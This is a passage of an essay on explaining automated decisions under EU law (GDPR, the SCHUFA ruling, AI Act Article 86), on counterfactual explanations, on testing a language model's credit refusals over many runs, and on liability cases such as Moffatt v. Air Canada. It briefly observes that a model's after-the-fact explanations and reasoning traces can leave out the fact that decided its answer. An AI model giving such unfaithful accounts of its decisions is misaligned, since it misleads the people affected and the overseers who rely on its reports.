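This right depends on a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling had largely prevented credit agencies from objecting that they only calculate a score and that the phone operator makes the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under that ruling, a score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

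The GDPR's rule on automated decisions is harder to apply when a recruiter reviews each case. Human review takes a decision outside the rule only if the reviewer has the training and authority to depart from the machine's suggestion. But on a widespread reading, a real review of each case was enough, even if automation bias led the reviewer to follow the machine anyway. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, that lawmakers deliberately gave Article 86 of the AI Act a wider reach.

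The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the current text. A person can demand an explanation from the deployer under these conditions:

- The deployer based its decision on the output of a system on the Act's main list of high-risk uses. Safety components of critical infrastructure are on that list but don't count here.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
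- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the right, and no lawful exception applies.

The deployer must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant whom the hotel chain's tool ranked 150th could therefore ask for one even though a recruiter approved the list. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the article covers any use liable to influence the result substantially. They also argue that a deployer can't avoid this duty by claiming it used a high-risk system only for a minor preparatory task.

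Explaining the system's role could be quite useful, even without any information about the model. If an applicant were told, "The tool ranked 200 applications, and our recruiter read the first 20," she would learn that nobody had read hers.

She can't use the article yet, though. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Act's timetable (reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*) makes no exception for it. But the rules that define which systems on the main list are high-risk don't start until 2 December 2027, so the article has nothing to apply to before then. The Commission explained this to member states in December 2025, when the delay was still a proposal, in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

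Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before that date only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the software company starts selling its recruitment tool in November 2027 and does not change its design, the 150th applicant may get no explanation under Article 86. Products built on language models change often, but it is debatable whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant design change.

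The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite its article on automated decisions as a list of cases in which companies may make them. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early draft by the member states appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that negotiations between the EU institutions were still to come. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, lists the protection of trade secrets among the position's aims. If that protection extended to requests like CK's, it could upset the balance the CJEU struck.

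Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports that a later ruling, from March 2026, lets companies refuse people who ask for their data only to claim compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. The ruling should not affect people in CK's position, because she wanted to understand and challenge the refusal of her phone contract, and the CJEU regards that as the main purpose of the right.

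### What could the deployer of a language model supply?

If the phone operator replaced the credit score with a language model that read each application and answered "accept" or "refuse", it could give CK the full text that went into the model, including the instructions and any documents the software retrieved. It could also tell her the model version and whether an employee reviewed the answer. The text would show her which of her data the operator had used, as the CJEU requires, and she might notice that one of the documents described somebody else's debts.

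The "principles actually applied" are harder to identify. The operator may have instructed the model to assess the applicant's ability to pay, but the model may not have followed that instruction. If the operator asks the model why it refused CK, it gets an explanation produced after the decision, and reasoning traces can leave out the fact that decided the answer. Either might read well in a letter, but an operator that sent CK one of them as the reason for her refusal could, like the credit agency, be giving her an explanation that doesn't match the decision.

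Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way round this problem in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the person's data that would have led to a different result, as the sentence about two years at the same address does. The company can give one without revealing its formula. Wachter and her colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see how they could get a better one next time.

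A useful counterfactual should change the person's data as little as possible. If f is the system, x the person's data and y′ the result she wanted, the counterfactual is the altered data x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = y′. To measure the distance, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much people typically differ in that respect, then add up the results. In the scoring example, the applicant could reach 620 by earning €6,000 more or by staying one more year at her address. If incomes typically differ by €12,000 and stays by four years, the distances are 0.5 and 0.25, so staying another year is the smaller change.

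Both counterfactuals are true, so the company can choose which one to send. If a different postcode would also have changed the result, the company could mention her income and leave out the postcode, which might have been evidence of discrimination. An authority that can order a company to search for particular counterfactuals would learn much more than an applicant who receives one.

### One application, 2,000 runs

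The operator could use the adviser's test of the neighbour's opinion to find out whether CK's address mattered. It would run the application many times as it stands and many times with only the length of her stay changed.

Suppose the model refuses the original application, which lists one year at the address, in 124 of 200 runs (62 per cent), and refuses a version listing five years in 70 of 200 (35 per cent). The difference is 27 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. With only 10 runs of each version, the margin would be more than 40 points, and the test could not reliably distinguish a 27-point difference from random variation.

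But changing a fact also changes the wording, and models can react to wording alone. The operator could therefore write the application in five ways that contain the same facts, and run each version 200 times with one year and 200 times with five years. These numbers are also invented.

| Wording | Refused with one year | Refused with five years | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 35% | 27 |
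| B | 48% | 30% | 18 |
| C | 55% | 34% | 21 |
| D | 71% | 45% | 26 |
| E | 66% | 41% | 25 |
| Average | 60% | 37% | 23 |

In the second column only the wording varies, yet the refusal rate ranges from 48 to 71 per cent, a spread as large as the average effect of time at the address. Someone who compared one year at the address in wording B (48 per cent) with five years in wording D (45 per cent) would conclude that the length of stay hardly mattered. Comparing rates within each row avoids this error because the wording is the same. The rate falls in all five rows, which is good evidence that a longer stay makes this model less likely to refuse this application.

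This evidence doesn't depend on anything the model wrote about itself, but it doesn't show how the model uses the address, or whether a fact that nobody varied matters more. Some changes also make the details of an application conflict. If the operator raised CK's age from 22 to 60 but left in the line about her first job, the model might react to the mismatch instead of the age. The operator also has to run the test on the version of the model that refused her, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn that version.

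The operator also can't truthfully write "with five years at your address, you would have been accepted". It could write that her chance of refusal would have been about 37 per cent instead of 60.

CK might be more interested to learn that when only the phrasing changes, the model accepts her in four runs out of ten, so her refusal was partly bad luck. That is a strong ground for a complaint, and no account of her finances would have revealed it. The operator could make its decisions more repeatable by running every application 100 times and following the majority. But with wording B the model refuses her less than half the time, so different wording could still get her the contract.

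### Does accountability require an explanation?

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right by arguing that people need explanations to look after their own interests when they deal with institutions that have power over them. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't plan around them or object when the institution breaks them. The CJEU reasons similarly that people can't properly contest a decision without understanding what led to it. Explanations can also expose errors, and CK's demand for one revealed two contradictory assessments.

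Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) of a "transparency fallacy". Most people have too little time, money and expertise to use an explanation, so a right that each person must exercise alone may protect few of them. CK's case also supports this argument. More than five years passed between her victory in the Austrian court and the CJEU's ruling, and the contract would have cost her about €640 over that time. Edwards and Veale see more promise in duties that apply before anyone complains, such as impact assessments and certification.

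Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford add in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that information about a system doesn't give anyone the power to change it. CK had a final judgment in her favour in 2019, but the city office that should have enforced it did nothing. They also argue that looking inside an algorithm can distract from the people and organisations around it. In CK's case the obstacle was that office, and a diagram of the scoring system would not have made it act.

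Alex John London questions whether explanation deserves priority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that convincing theories have often supported treatments that did harm. He would rather have a system that careful tests have shown to be reliable for a specific task than a less accurate one that people can explain.

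This argument is persuasive for diagnosis, where later tests often show who was right. It is less persuasive for credit, because an operator that refuses a customer never finds out whether she would have paid. Its records can show which accepted customers didn't pay, but not which refused customers would have, so it has the least evidence about the people with most reason to complain. A reliable system can also be unfair. For example, a postcode might predict unpaid bills quite well and still be a bad reason to refuse someone a phone.

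In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that we accept a judge's or a manager's stated reasons without an account of what happened in their brain, even though unconscious bias may have shaped the decision. They argue that a machine's decisions should be explained at the same level, in terms of aims and considerations. The CJEU's ruling fits this view well, since the court requires intelligible principles and considers a formula inadequate.

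However, people hold managers to the reasons they give. A manager who tells CK that she moved too recently can expect the next applicant to quote this back, and colleagues will think less of a manager who ignores it. A model's stated reason in one conversation doesn't commit it to anything in the next. The operator can make such a commitment by publishing its criteria and testing whether the model follows them. One model may also decide every application the operator receives, so its bias can affect every applicant, while a manager's bias would affect only that manager's customers. Both differences justify asking more of the operator, though not necessarily more detail about the model.

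In *Beyond Transparency and Explainability* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2024), Kristian González Barman, Nathan Wood and Pawel Pawlowski recommend putting usage guidelines ahead of explainability for language models. The guidelines would tell users which tasks a model does well or badly, and how to write prompts and check the answers for a given purpose. This is sensible advice for the operator's staff, and a guideline could forbid them to use a chatbot for credit decisions. But CK never used the system, so she could benefit from a guideline only if the staff followed it and she had a way to find out when they didn't.

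### Records, tests, appeals and liability

Other arrangements can also make a company answer for a decision. The table compares what each would do for someone in CK's position.

| Arrangement | What she could get from it | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Proof of which data and instructions went in, and who approved the result | Whether the result was right |
| Testing | Error rates, and differences between groups of applicants | Whether she is one of the errors |
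| Appeal | A new decision from someone with the power to change the old one | The same fault in the cases of people who don't appeal |
| Liability | Compensation | Losses that are too small or too hard to prove |

Records, appeals and testing work best together. The reviewer in an appeal should decide from the application before looking at the model's refusal, and needs records to know what the application contained. Appeals also produce data for testing. If reviewers overturn 30 of 100 contested refusals, the operator has a reason to examine the ones that nobody contested.

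Liability can work without any information about the system. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date, even after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. The airline refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after the trip.

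In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's small claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

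Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. Moffatt therefore didn't need the AI literacy to distrust the chatbot. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate and that Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

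Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had used. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT came out. The tribunal could decide the case without knowing, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and anyone could compare it with the airline's policy. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but a tenant who lost money because the housing charity told her "two months" could make a similar argument. She would need the letter, the statute and proof of her loss, and the charity could hardly defend itself by explaining how the model arrived at the number.

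CK could not have won with a screenshot of the refusal. The chatbot's answer was wrong in itself, but an operator may turn down a customer. The refusal was wrong if it rested on somebody else's debts, an unlawful criterion or a miscalculated score, and she could not have learned from a screenshot which, if any, of these had happened.
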